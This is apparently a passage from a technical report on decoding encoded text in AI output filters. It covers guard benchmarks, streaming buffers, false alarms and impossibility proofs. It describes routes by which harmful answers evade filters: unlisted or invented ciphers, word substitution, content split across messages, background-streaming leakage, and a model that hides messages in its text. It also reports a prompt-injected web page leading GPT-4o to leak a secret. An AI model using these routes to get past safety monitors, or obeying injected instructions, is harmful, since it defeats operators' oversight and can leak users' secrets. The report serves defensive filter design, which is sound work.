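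A defended system seems about four times safer if results are averaged over the eleven attacks than if a request counts as broken when any attack succeeds, because different attacks succeed on different requests. DecipherGuard's 94.05% is an average of this kind. It is the right figure for estimating the share of attack prompts the system blocks in a mixed stream, but it overstates protection against a user who keeps trying until something works.

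Base64 is only one of the eleven attacks, so none of these totals measures the effect of a Base64 decoder alone. All five guards screened prompts, and monitoring the model's responses was explicitly out of scope.

### What is missing for outputs

No published study appears to measure how much more an output filter catches when a model's harmful answers in Base64, hexadecimal, ROT13 or Morse are decoded first. Measuring this would require running the same filter on the same encoded answers with and without a decoder. Every large gain reported above comes from tests on prompts, except Maskey and colleagues' result, in which the guard read answers that were already in plain language.

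Two other tests come closer because they screened model outputs. Rahman and Kim's decoding guard screened an agent's outgoing messages, but those messages leaked a secret value, which a filter can find by exact match, unlike harmful prose. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026), Llama Guard 3 screened 371 model outputs containing secrets and still blocked more than 70% when the secret was in ROT13 or reversed. The same guard blocked only 2 in 100 ROT13 prompts. It probably blocked more in this test because the text around each secret was not encoded, so the result doesn't show how a guard handles a fully encoded answer.

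The prompt results are still a reasonable starting point for an estimate, because a decoder works the same way on prompts and outputs. But each of the three numbers in the formula could be different for outputs.

The block rate on plain text, b, depends heavily on the material. Llama Guard 3 blocked 98% of the plain harmful prompts in Zhang and colleagues' test and 82% in Yang and colleagues'. The rate may also differ for harmful answers, because a request often states its purpose openly, while an answer may be a list of quantities and steps that seems harmless without the question. An operator should measure b on plain answers first, since decoding won't raise the catch rate above it.

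The block rate on encoded text, e, may be higher for outputs than for prompts if the model describes the encoded passage in plain sentences around it. It may also be higher if the guard receives the user's question. Either would make the gain from decoding smaller than the prompt tests suggest, even if the decoder works equally well.

The share that the decoder recovers, r, could be higher or lower for outputs than for prompts. It could be lower because a model that writes Base64 itself may get some characters wrong, whereas test prompts are usually encoded by a program, which makes no mistakes. It could be higher because answers tend to be much longer than prompts, and the correct Caesar shift is easier to identify in a longer text. The harmful prompts in Zhang and colleagues' test averaged only 86 characters, so DecipherGuard's 85% on Caesar prompts may be too low for a full answer.

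Nobody seems to have measured the false alarms either. A fair test would use legitimate requests for encoded text and count how many of the answers the filter blocks with and without the decoder. Plain-English Alpaca prompts wouldn't work for this test, because they give the decoder nothing to decode.

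## How does decoding fit into a live system without blocking ordinary work?

Most of the encoded text a public chatbot writes is probably harmless, because programmers, system administrators and students need it for their work. A filter that decodes answers has to let this text through while the answer is still appearing on the user's screen.

### Encoded text in honest answers

| What the answer contains | What it decodes to | What the filter should do |
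|---|---|---|
| Image embedded in a web page | Binary data, or text if the image is an SVG drawing | Use an image classifier if there is one, and send SVG to the text classifier |
| Access token | Two short texts and a binary signature | Classify the texts and ignore the signature |
| Certificate | Binary data with a few readable names in it | Classify any long readable run |
| Percent-encoded link | The same link in ordinary characters | Always classify the decoded link |
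| Hexadecimal dump of a file | Whatever the file holds | Remove the extra columns, join the pairs, then decode |
| Programming exercise | A short sample such as "hello world" | Classify it |
| Puzzle or spoiler in ROT13 or Morse | A sentence or two | Classify it |

An access token is a string that a program presents to show that it may use a service. One common kind, the JSON Web Token, consists of three pieces of URL-safe Base64 separated by dots. The first two hold structured text, such as a user's name and an expiry time, and usually begin with eyJ, the Base64 encoding of an opening brace and quotation mark. The filter should still decode strings that begin this way, because the middle piece can hold any text and decoding it takes well under a millisecond. It should then test each text value separately, because the surrounding numbers and punctuation can make the whole piece fail a language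 test.

Certificates, which websites use to prove their identity, are binary files that people usually exchange as Base64. Once decoded, they fail a test for printable characters even though they contain readable names. A filter can extract the runs of readable text, as the Unix program `strings` does, and classify those long enough to be a sentence.

A hexadecimal dump puts spaces between pairs of digits, so a search for long unbroken runs misses it. It also has a column of positions on the left and often a column of readable characters on the right, and the decoder has to drop these columns before joining the pairs.

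Puzzles are easy to decode but can still cause false alarms. If the solution to a murder mystery is in ROT13, the decoded text may mention poison and a body, and a guard that wrongly flags crime fiction in plain English will wrongly flag this too.

An operator who blocks unreadable data, such as keys and encrypted files, will stop a lot of ordinary programming work. A better default is to let it through and record that the filter couldn't read it.

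Long stretches of binary data also slow the classifier. A 30-kilobyte image takes up 40,000 characters of Base64, which the filter can replace in the classifier's copy with a short note such as "PNG image". The filter should first check that the whole file is valid, because a matching signature covers only the first few bytes.

### Decoding while the answer is still appearing

A streamed answer reaches the user while the model is still writing it. A decoder can keep up by decoding each group of four Base64 characters as soon as it is complete. Suppose bWVldCBhdCBub29u arrives in three pieces: bWVldC, BhdCBu and b29u. The decoder turns the first four characters into "mee" and keeps the remaining dC. It joins dC to the next piece to get dCBhdCBu, which decodes to "t at n". The last piece decodes to "oon".

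In the meantime the classifier has only "meet at n" to judge. Recognising the encoded stretch in time is harder, because four or eight letters are weak evidence of Base64. A cautious decoder therefore waits for about sixteen characters, and by then a system that forwards text immediately has sent the user twelve characters of plaintext in encoded form.

The operator can hold text back, check it in batches, or send it and cut the answer off if a check fails. The table compares four arrangements for a 6,000-character answer, which takes the model 20 seconds to write at an assumed 300 characters a second.

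| Arrangement | Wait before the first text | Base64 plaintext that can get out before the filter reacts |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer | 20 s | None |
| Hold 1,024 characters, then check every 500 | 3.4 s | About 375 characters |
| Hold and check each block of 50 characters | 0.2 s plus the check | Earlier blocks that seemed harmless |
| Send at once and check in the background, up to 1,000 characters behind | None | About 750 characters |

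At about six characters per word, 750 characters is 125 words, enough for a short set of instructions.

Vendors document versions of all four. By default, OpenAI's Guardrails library finishes every check before showing any output (*Streaming vs Blocking*). Cisco documents a gateway that holds the first 1,024 bytes and scans again whenever the text has grown by 500 characters. The 375 in the table assumes that this gateway forwards text between scans. Amazon's cloud service scans each chunk before sending it by default, but it can also send chunks immediately and scan them in the background (AWS, *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*). Microsoft offers a background mode for the OpenAI models it hosts, and guarantees a filter signal within about 1,000 characters of the violation.

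Developers may choose background checking because users notice delay, but it lets users see some of what the filter is meant to stop. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for developers, addresses complaints that answers arrive slowly and in big chunks, and passes on the advice to switch to Microsoft's background filter. tianpan.co's *The Streaming Rollback Problem* (2026), a blog post, quotes OpenAI's warning that in streaming mode "violative content may briefly appear before guardrails trigger", and notes that this gives users enough time to take a screenshot.

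Small blocks keep the delay short but require more classifier calls. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) sets the default interval at 50 characters, which would mean 120 calls for the answer in the table. At the 333 ms per call that Yang and colleagues measured for an 8-billion-parameter guard, 120 calls take 40 seconds, twice as long as the model needs to write the answer. Better hardware would narrow the gap. Cisco avoids these calls by applying only pattern rules during streaming. A decoder could run then too, but pattern rules are much worse than a guard model at classifying decoded prose.

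One version of Cunningham and colleagues' system reduces computation by using a small classifier to screen all traffic and escalate about 10% of it to a larger classifier. Escalation doesn't block the answer. A decoder fits easily into this system because finding readable text under an encoding is a good reason to escalate.

Holding back only suspicious text would probably work better than any fixed buffer. The filter holds each word until the next space, then releases it if it is short. If more than sixteen Base64 or hexadecimal characters appear without a space, the filter holds the whole run until the classifier has checked the decoded text. Readers of ordinary prose wait a few hundredths of a second, and only people who receive encoded text or very long names wait longer. ROT13 and Morse contain spaces, so they need a different trigger. Holding one sentence at a time and testing whether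 it is language would delay a 100-character sentence by about a third of a second.

### Giving the classifier both versions

The classifier should get both the original and the decoded text, because decoding can lose some of what the original contained. *Recursive language models for jailbreak detection* (2026) describes a detector for prompts that instead uses only the decoded text in later steps if the input is long enough, consists mostly of Base64 characters and decodes successfully. If a long English answer contains one Base64 sentence, decoding the whole text will normally fail, and the detector will then analyse the answer without decoding it.

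The simplest way to keep the context is to leave the encoded text in place and add the decoded text after it. If the answer is "The plan for Friday is bWVldCBhdCBub29u, so don't be late", the classifier's copy is "The plan for Friday is bWVldCBhdCBub29u [decoded from Base64: meet at noon], so don't be late".

Telling a model that a request is encoded can make it refuse harmless requests. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, gave four open chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters harmless requests inside a template that announces an encoding and asks the model to work with it. In one condition they left the requests in plain English, so the template was the only change. Llama 3.1 refused 10 of 100 harmless requests without the template and 83 with it. Qwen2.5 refused 11 without it and 12 with it.

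Guards seem less sensitive to such wording. When Zhang and colleagues put plain text inside a sentence that named an encoding, the sentence had little effect on Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. Still, the Llama result is a good reason to test any label on harmless plain text before using it.

Decoded text can also contain instructions aimed at the classifier, such as a request to rate the answer safe. Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, recommends treating decoded content as untrusted until a system has classified it again, and attaching a record of origin to each segment. The classifier's own instructions should say that everything inside the decoder's label is material to judge. The filter should also remove any imitation of that label from the model's answer so the classifier can tell which text came from the decoder.

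### Text that exists only after a program runs

A model can write a short program that builds a sentence from a list of numbers, and the user reads the sentence after running it. The decoder can find a Base64 or hexadecimal string in a program like any other, but if the program computes the characters, the answer may contain nothing that matches a known scheme.

Running the program would reveal the text, but it isn't a sensible routine step. The filter would have to execute untrusted code in an isolated environment, for every programming language the model can write. Many programs need files, libraries or input that the filter doesn't have. Others never finish, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. Even a successful run shows only what the program did that time, since its output can depend on the date or the user's input.

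An option that takes less computation is to evaluate only expressions with a fixed result, such as two quoted strings joined together or a list of character codes converted to letters. This is called constant folding, and compilers do it routinely. It carries little risk because the evaluator performs only a short list of harmless operations, but it misses anything that depends on other functions.

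A language model can also work out what a program prints by reading it. This is slow and can go wrong on long loops, so it makes more sense as a second check on answers that already look suspicious.

Some chatbots run code for the user and show the result. In that case the output already exists, and the filter should screen it as if the model had written it.

For everything else, the operator depends on a classifier that reads the code. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds support for coding use cases* (2025) claims that its content filters now detect harmful content in code as they do in text and images. That helps with harmful words in the code, but it may not help with a harmful sentence that the program assembles from numbers.

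### What vendors document about decoding

The most detailed public account is *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, an October 2025 post from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. AWS does not decode prompts, arguing that trying to undo every nested or embedded encoding in real time would take too much computation and cause false positives on product codes, technical documentation and code examples. It lets encoded prompts through and relies on its output filters to catch harmful answers.

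AWS offers two measures against encoded answers but describes no step that decodes them. A prompt filter blocks requests for encoded output, and customers can ban encoded text in both prompts and answers by defining it as a forbidden topic. Microsoft's *Content filtering* similarly lists a request to talk only in URL encoding as an example of an attack on the model.

AWS's case against decoding is weaker than it looks, because only the Caesar shifts take much computing time and the plaintext check keeps product codes that decode to gibberish away from the classifier. Banning encoded text, unlike decoding it, would block everything in the table of honest answers, and AWS recommends a ban only for high-security environments.

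In one of AWS's examples, a customer has forbidden discussion of Amazon's shares, and the model gives the company's stock symbol, AMZN, in Base64 as QU1aTg. A minimum length or a dictionary test would discard this string, because it has only six characters and no padding, and AMZN isn't an English word. When the whole answer is a single string, a filter could skip those tests and send any printable decoded text to the classifier.

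OpenAI's *Contains PII* describes a narrower check than harm screening. The check looks for personal data such as email addresses and telephone numbers, and can optionally decode Base64, URL-encoded and hexadecimal strings. This option is off by default. When the check masks an encoded email address, it labels the address EMAIL_ADDRESS_ENCODED to distinguish it from a plain one.

Personal data is easier to detect than harmful prose because an email address, for example, has a fixed form that a pattern can confirm. But OpenAI tells developers to block personal data at the output stage, since masking doesn't work there. With decoding turned on, an invented email address inside a sample access token could therefore get a programmer's whole answer blocked.

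### Measuring false alarms on harmless encoded text

AWS advises customers to test their filters on legitimate content that resembles an encoding, but it publishes no false-alarm figures. Researchers have rarely measured how often such content triggers false alarms. Zhang, Xu and colleagues read eleven papers on attacks that transform the prompt, along with XSTest and OR-Bench, two widely used tests of whether models refuse harmless requests. Neither test mentions encodings, ciphers or Base64.

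Their experiment shows why the omission matters. They took 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching subjects, rewrote them with look-alike letters from other alphabets, and put them in the template described above. The table shows how many of each 100 the models refused.

| Model | Harmless, plain | Harmless, look-alike letters | Harmful, look-alike letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 99 | 98 |
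| Qwen2.5 7B | 11 | 33 | 88 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 16 | 50 | 93 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 64 | 91 |

Llama refused almost everything, so it looks like the safest of the four if you read only the last column. Qwen refused nearly as many harmful requests and still answered two-thirds of the harmless ones.

The result doesn't hold for every encoding. With mathematical bold letters, Llama refused 59 harmful and 41 harmless requests. None of the four models could read Base64, so the experiment doesn't show how a model that can read it would behave. The experiment also measured whether chat models refuse prompts, whereas an output filter screens answers.

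Zhang and colleagues' test of Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard is closer to the filter case, though it too used prompts. The block rates below for harmless prompts are the reported rate for harmful prompts minus the reported gap between the two.

| Form of the harmless prompt | Blocked by Llama Guard 3 | Blocked by WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language | 23 | 45 |
| Look-alike letters | 39 | 23 |
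| Invisible characters between the letters | 29 | 23 |
| Words in reverse order | 29 | 29 |

WildGuard is stricter than Llama Guard 3 on plain text, but Llama Guard 3 blocks at least as many harmless prompts in all the other rows. Llama Guard 3 blocked 53 of 100 harmless prompts written in full-width letters, and converting those letters to ordinary ones might reduce that to about 23. For WildGuard, restoring look-alike letters might raise false alarms from 23 to 45. Decoding can therefore raise or lower the false-alarm rate, depending on the guard and the encoding.

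Maskey and colleagues' decryption test is the most encouraging evidence, but its 78 harmless texts per cipher are far too few to detect the error rates that matter in a public service. Cunningham and colleagues report that their production system flags 0.05% of real traffic. They say the previous system flagged 0.38%, which was one of the reasons its use was limited.

A low overall false-alarm rate can hide a serious problem for people who need encodings. If one answer in 1,000 contains encoded text and the filter wrongly blocks half of those, the overall rate rises by only 0.05 percentage points, but anyone who works with tokens or certificates will find the product useless. The operator therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate among encoded answers separately. Showing with 95% confidence that this rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless encoded answers with no false alarms.

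## What gets past a fixed list of schemes?

A decoder recovers text only if its developers wrote a rule for the scheme. Rahman and Kim measured what happens without one. Their test is the clearest for outputs, because the guard screened what a model sent out.

### A test with listed and unlisted schemes

Rahman and Kim gave GPT-4o, running as an agent, a dummy secret and told it not to share it. They asked it to summarise a web page containing instructions to send the secret, written in a particular form, to an outside server. The tools only recorded what the model tried to send, so nothing left the machine. They ran 20 trials for each written form and repeated the test with two guards. One guard searched the outgoing message for the literal secret. The other first removed separators and decoded Base64, hexadecimal and backwards text, then searched. The table shows the percentage of trials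 in which the secret got out.

| Written form | No guard | Literal match | Decode, then match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Backwards | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Hexadecimal | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| Base64 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Separated by hyphens | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Separated by spaces | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| *Average of these six* | 56.7 | 50.0 | 0 |
| ROT13 (held out) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Caesar shift by three (held out) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
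| Base32 (held out) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Average of the held-out three* | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

In the first six forms, the decoding guard stopped all 68 leaks, while the literal match stopped only the 8 plain copies. Neither guard stopped any of the 20 leaks in ROT13.

The 33.3% attack success rate for held-out encodings averages ROT13, which always got through, with Base32 and the Caesar shift, which the model never used to leak the secret, even with no guard in place. When Rahman and Kim asked GPT-4o directly to write the secret in Base32, it failed all ten times. It could write the Caesar shift but didn't follow the web page's instruction to do so. The guard therefore stopped none of the leaks in held-out schemes, and the paper's conclusion understates this by putting ROT13's success at 33%.

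GPT-4o dates from May 2024. A newer model that can write Base32 could leak harmful content past the same guard, even though GPT-4o leaked none in that encoding.

All three held-out schemes are public, and a developer could add them in an afternoon. The test therefore shows the effect of leaving schemes out, not a limit of decoding itself. Rahman and Kim are equally frank about the good result, calling the decoding guard "a tautology at one remove" because it reversed exactly the forms they had written it to reverse. Anyone who tests a decoder should have somebody else choose the schemes.

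A known secret is also much easier to screen for than harmful content. The guard can try every decoding and look for an exact match, so it needs no plaintext check or classifier and will almost never raise a false alarm on a random-looking value. The 0% is therefore a best case for decoding, because harmful content has no fixed wording and the decoded text has to go to a classifier, which misses some harmful text even in plain language.

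Rahman and Kim prefer defences that don't read the message, such as letting the agent send data only to approved servers, or keeping the secret away from the part of the agent that reads the web page. Neither helps much with harm screening in a chatbot. There, the output goes to the user who asked for it and the harmful knowledge comes from the model's own weights, so a filter for harmful answers has to read the text.

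### Which gaps a longer list can close

A decoder can miss content for at least five reasons, and adding schemes fully solves only one of them.

| What the model writes | Why the decoder misses it | Would a longer list help? |
|---|---|---|
| A standard scheme that isn't on the list | It has no rule for that scheme | Yes |
| Text rewritten by a rule agreed in the conversation | The rule exists only in that conversation | Only if the rule resembles a known scheme |
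| Ordinary words that stand for other words | The answer already reads as plain language | No |
| Content split across messages | Each message holds only a part | No, though joining the messages sometimes would |
| Text encrypted with a secret key | It doesn't have the key | No |

Adding standard schemes with their own alphabets to the list takes almost no extra computing time, unlike adding the Caesar shifts. The list also needs to cover only the schemes the protected model can write. An operator can identify these by asking the model for harmless sentences in every scheme that a tool like CyberChef supports and checking which come out right. The results will change with each new model, so the operator has to repeat the test.

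Rules that a user and a model agree on themselves are harder to decode. For example, they might replace each letter with another according to a scrambled alphabet. There are 26! (about 4 × 10²⁶) such alphabets, far too many to try, but a program can work out the right one from the text because the replacement preserves the patterns of the language. Choosing one alphabet out of 26! takes about 88 bits of information, and English has roughly 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter, so about 28 letters are enough in principle, though real solvers need more. A developer could add a solver to the decoder to cover every scrambled alphabet, but the search would be slower. A less regular rule would still get through, unless the filter can find it in the conversation.

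A decoder has nothing to reverse when an output uses ordinary words to stand for others. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers got past a classifier that read only the output by using simple word swaps, metaphors and riddles.

If a model splits one Base64 string across two messages, a filter that keeps the earlier message can join them and decode the whole, but not if the messages belong to separate conversations. Joining doesn't help when every piece is harmless in plain language. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, give the example of ransomware, whose separate functions can each have an ordinary purpose. This gets past every kind of filter, since the operator would want to allow each answer on its own. The user has to know how the parts fit together, which rules out many people, although Glukhov and colleagues add that the model might supply that knowledge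 too. Rahman and Kim's agent took only one step, so their test doesn't cover a secret that a model spreads over several outgoing messages.

Encryption with a secret key is the hardest case in theory, but a language model without tools is bad at it, because one arithmetic slip can ruin the result. Glukhov and colleagues note that a code interpreter removes this obstacle. A program can encrypt only text that it receives or builds, so the plaintext exists inside the interpreter first. If the operator runs the interpreter, a filter can screen the program and its inputs before encryption. That is probably the best place to catch encrypted answers, because a filter without the key cannot read them afterwards.

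### What the impossibility proofs show

Two groups of researchers have proved that output filters can't work in general, but under assumptions that mostly don't hold for public encodings.

Glukhov and colleagues assume that a model can apply any reversible rewriting a user describes, and that the user may know how to reverse it. For any harmless answer A and harmful answer B, some reversible rule swaps the two and leaves every other text alone. If the user might be following that rule, A could be B in disguise, so a filter that blocks B should also block A. The same argument applies to every harmless answer, so a consistent filter must either block everything or allow everything.

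The weak point is that the swapping rule contains B, the harmful answer, so a user who can write the rule down gains nothing from the model. In practice, the rules that matter are those someone can state without knowing the answer. Glukhov and colleagues accept this when they discuss practical limits, and turn to encryption as the realistic case. The proof doesn't cover Base64, because it assumes the filter has no method for reversing the text, and the method for reversing Base64 is public.

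A separate argument concerns answers that contain programs. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour is acceptable. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited, but the problem is still hard in practice, as antivirus developers know. This difficulty affects text that exists only after a program runs, which a decoder can't read anyway.

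The newer proof, in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), needs no shared secret. It hides the content in a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. In the best-known version, the puzzle consists of two numbers, r and n, where n is the product of two secret primes. To solve it, a program starts with r and, t times in a row, squares the current number and takes the remainder after dividing by n.

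With r = 2, n = 253 and t = 10, the results run 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and 71, so the solution is 71. Cryptographers know no general way to skip ahead, and extra processors don't help because every step needs the result of the one before. But the person who made the puzzle knows that 253 = 11 × 23. By a theorem of Euler's, that person can replace the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 with its remainder after division by (11 − 1) × (23 − 1) = 220, which is 144. The remainder of 2¹⁴⁴ is also 71. Ten steps are too few for the shortcut to save much, but it takes about the same effort when t is a billion. (Real puzzles use primes hundreds of digits long, since anyone can factor 253.)

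Ball and colleagues use a time-lock puzzle to hide a message inside normal-looking text. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose each token. Their model replaces these numbers with an encrypted message whose key is the solution to the puzzle. Until someone solves the puzzle, the numbers look random, so the text looks like an ordinary model's harmless output. A recipient who knows the probabilities that the ordinary model assigns to each token can recover the numbers from the text, solve the puzzle and read the message.

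Ball and colleagues prove that for every model there is another, about equally fast, whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can tell from the first model's harmless ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved. It also assumes that someone has built the model to hide messages, so it doesn't show how ordinary models behave. Ball and colleagues call the model's behaviour "stylized". An earlier version, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), defends the result on the grounds that theoretical weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real attacks, such as the theft of more than 60 million dollars from Ethereum contracts in 2016.

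The assumption about computing time is harder to accept. In the 2025 version, the filter may be more powerful than the model but must run in polynomial time, which roughly means its running time can't grow exponentially. To defeat every such filter, both versions make the puzzle's solving time grow exponentially with the model's running time, so for a large model, no human reader could solve the puzzle either. A weaker claim is easier to believe. A user may have an afternoon to recover a message while a filter has half a second, so a puzzle that takes an hour to solve would stop the filter but not the user.

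Public encodings give the user no such advantage. A computer decodes Base64 about as fast as it encodes it, and Yang and colleagues' decoder took 0.2 ms for a prompt. Ball and colleagues also say that output filters are "trivial to construct" wherever it is easy to tell whether an output is harmful. A decoded Base64 answer is as easy to judge as the same answer in plain language, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a decoder for public schemes to fail. It does rule out any guarantee that an answer contains nothing hidden, however long the list of schemes, and a filter that stops after a fixed time will miss anything that takes longer to decode.

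The 2026 version also reports an experiment that is more worrying for everyday filters than the theorem. Ball and colleagues sent 1,097 jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) to three models fine-tuned to answer harmful questions, and had each guard screen both the prompts and the answers. Of the answers to prompts it had let through, Llama Guard 2 passed 59% to 67%, and ShieldGemma, Google's guard, passed 83% to 90%. The answers were in plain language, so a decoder would not have changed them. Some may have been harmless, but if most were harmful, either guard would probably miss more than half of such answers even with a perfect decoder in front of it.

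### How much ability a model loses under obfuscation

Hiding an answer can make it worse, which limits the harm even when the filter fails. Cunningham and colleagues tested the two attacks described earlier on GPQA Diamond, a science test with four options per question. Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other, while guessing alone would score 25%.

Cunningham and colleagues didn't find this very reassuring. They expected attackers to find other attacks that preserve more of the model's ability, because the losses under these two differed so much.

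Newer measurements support that worry. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models on five sets of biology questions, with and without each of 28 attacks, 19 of which used a cipher or encoding. For each attack, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, as a determined user would. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost 33.1% of its score on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% when it could reason at maximum length.

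Part of the reason is that stronger models are better at reading ciphers. In transcripts from three models, Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between success at decoding and success on the question, and Opus 4.5 could decode ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. Longer reasoning also seems to help. They cite earlier work showing that models struggle to reason in a cipher even when they can translate it accurately. A model that reasons in plain language and encodes only its final answer should therefore lose much less performance than one that has to reason in the cipher.

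The loss also matters less when the model is more capable. On all five sets of questions, Opus 4.6 with the attacks applied still scored higher than Sonnet 4.5 without them, and on four it came within a few points of Opus 4.5's normal score. Someone who evades the filter on the newest model gets roughly the ability of the previous one, and that level rises with each generation.

Obfuscation still reduces performance on harder tasks. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which needs the most reasoning, and 12.0% on the set that relies most on recall. In a preliminary test with a subset of the attacks, a version of Opus 4.6 lost an average of 40% on an agentic task.

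These figures don't isolate how much performance a model loses by writing an encoded answer. Only eight of the 28 attacks in the study's catalogue disguise the output, and the questions are multiple choice, so the final answer is one letter. A model has far more chances to make a mistake when it writes long instructions in Base64. The study also covers only one company's models and uses harmless questions in place of harmful ones. The loss on encoded outputs will probably shrink in the same way, but nobody has shown this.

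### Does a decoder make evasion easier to notice?

Rahman and Kim argue that a decoding guard is still useful because it forces an attacker to invent an encoding that the guard can't reverse. They call this "a narrower and more conspicuous move, but not a closed door".

A decoder makes evasion take more effort. Without one, a user only has to ask for Base64 and paste the result into a free tool. With one, the user has to think of a rule, explain it to the model, check that the model follows it, and find a way to reverse it. Many people would probably give up, though nobody has measured how many. Those who continue may get worse answers. Zhu and colleagues tested their attacks against Anthropic's classifier, which reads the prompt and the answer together, and most of the attacks almost never got through. The complex ciphers that got through in 52% to 92% of cases reduced the model's ability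 by about a third.

But only one person has to make the effort if others can copy the method. Rahman and Kim saw this with the wording of their web pages. Thirteen pages that they wrote around new ideas all failed, in 130 trials, while an attacker who tries three rewordings of an idea that already works would succeed about 96% of the time. An encoding rule that works would probably spread in the same way. The strongest attackers may not need an encoding. One automated attack in Zhu and colleagues' study leaves the question itself unchanged, so a decoder would do nothing against it. That attack got past the classifier in 92% to 100% of cases and reduced the model's ability by less than 5%.

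Evasion is easier to notice when a detector is told to look for it. Rahman and Kim asked a small model, GPT-4o-mini, to check web pages for instructions to disclose or encode a secret, and it flagged all 30 pages that requested a held-out scheme. They caution that a general detector might do worse, because they had told the model what to look for. The model also read only the incoming pages, not the outgoing messages. By contrast, the ordinary guards that Zhang and colleagues tested almost never blocked a prompt just because it looked encoded.

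Text that the decoder can't read is conspicuous, but an operator has to build something to detect it. The simplest step is to record every long stretch of such text and compare the records across an account's answers. One unreadable key in an answer about setting up a server means very little, but page after page of unreadable text in reply to questions unrelated to code or data is much more suspicious. Glukhov and colleagues recommend user monitoring and access controls for the same reason, and computer security specialists already use both for problems that no filter can solve. These records would reveal encryption and invented ciphers, but not answers in which ordinary words stand for others, because those contain nothing unreadable.

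## Is a decoder still needed if the classifier learns encodings or sees the conversation?

A decoder makes up for a classifier that can't read encoded text, so an operator could improve the classifier instead. Developers have trained classifiers on disguised text, given them the user's request along with the answer, and had a language model restate the text in plain words before classification. All three methods can catch disguises that no list of encoding schemes covers. Whether they make a decoder unnecessary depends on how well they handle ordinary encodings, which researchers have rarely measured separately.

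### Training the classifier on disguised text

The published guards that Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested missed nearly every harmful prompt in Base64, hexadecimal or ROT13. Anthropic trained its own classifiers to do better, as Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They started from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. A language model generated prompts and answers on each subject, and the researchers altered these examples without changing their meaning, for example by translating or paraphrasing them, applying known jailbreak techniques, or combining these methods.

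The paper doesn't name Base64 among the training transformations, and it omits some details to protect the system. The training data probably did include encoded text, since the test set used ciphers and the paper reports that some of the test's text modifications overlapped with those in training.

In a test of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. Classifiers trained on more kinds of transformation were generally more robust.

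Sharma and colleagues also set aside 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from training, and the output classifier did even better on these. They explain that the techniques were new to the classifier that screens prompts, but the answers they produced weren't necessarily unusual. The unfamiliar techniques also tended to make the model's answers worse, and the researchers suspect that poor answers look more suspicious. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the output classifier had learned to read unfamiliar ciphers.

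A public test showed the limits of this training. In February 2025, 339 people tried to get past the classifiers in more than 300,000 chats. According to Anthropic's report on the demo (2025), four of them got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions, one by using the same strategy throughout. Ciphers and encodings that got past the output classifier were among the most successful methods. Anthropic doesn't list them, so it's unclear how many a decoder would have caught. A decoder would catch standard Base64 but not an encoding that a participant had made up.

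### Blocking ciphers without reading them

Sharma and colleagues also trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication. The instructions it receives with each conversation tell it to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the cipher contains, and any conversation too obfuscated to understand.

This rule covers invented ciphers, for which a decoder has no built-in method. It can work even if the classifier can't read the answer, because the user usually has to explain the cipher first. But it also catches harmless users, such as a teacher who invents a substitution cipher for a class puzzle. A decoder with a substitution solver could recover the puzzle and let it through. The instructions are unclear on whether a request to "answer in Base64", which the model already knows, counts as teaching.

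The strict rule suits these classifiers because Anthropic built them only to stop information about chemical weapons. Whatever they learn about encodings therefore doesn't help catch other kinds of harm. A decoder can pass its plaintext to any number of classifiers, each for a different subject.

### Decoding to grade answers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues used a language model to decode answers in order to grade jailbreaks, not to filter outputs. They judged whether an attack had worked by comparing the model's answer with a list of key facts, which they couldn't do while the answer was in Base64.

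The step takes two calls to a language model:

1. One call receives the prompt but not the answer. The model works out how the prompt might disguise the answer, writes instructions for undoing the disguise, and states whether the answer is likely to need decoding.
2. The other call receives those instructions and the answer. The model rewrites the answer in plain English, and leaves it alone if it is already plain.

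The instructions for both calls forbid the model to add, remove or correct any information. Otherwise, a language model decoding a garbled chemistry answer might fill the gaps from its own knowledge, and the grader would then credit the attack with facts that the user never received. A program that reverses Base64 doesn't need this instruction, because it turns a wrong character into a wrong byte and has no way to infer the right one.

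In a live filter, the same two calls could recover a rule that exists only in that conversation, including a table of substituted words, because the first call reads the prompt. A fixed list can't do this. But the second call has to write out the whole answer again, which would take another 20 seconds for a 6,000-character answer at the 300 characters a second assumed earlier. The model could also make copying mistakes or refuse. In the 2025 demo, the automatic grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and about 10% for one of the eight questions.

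### Reading the answer together with the request

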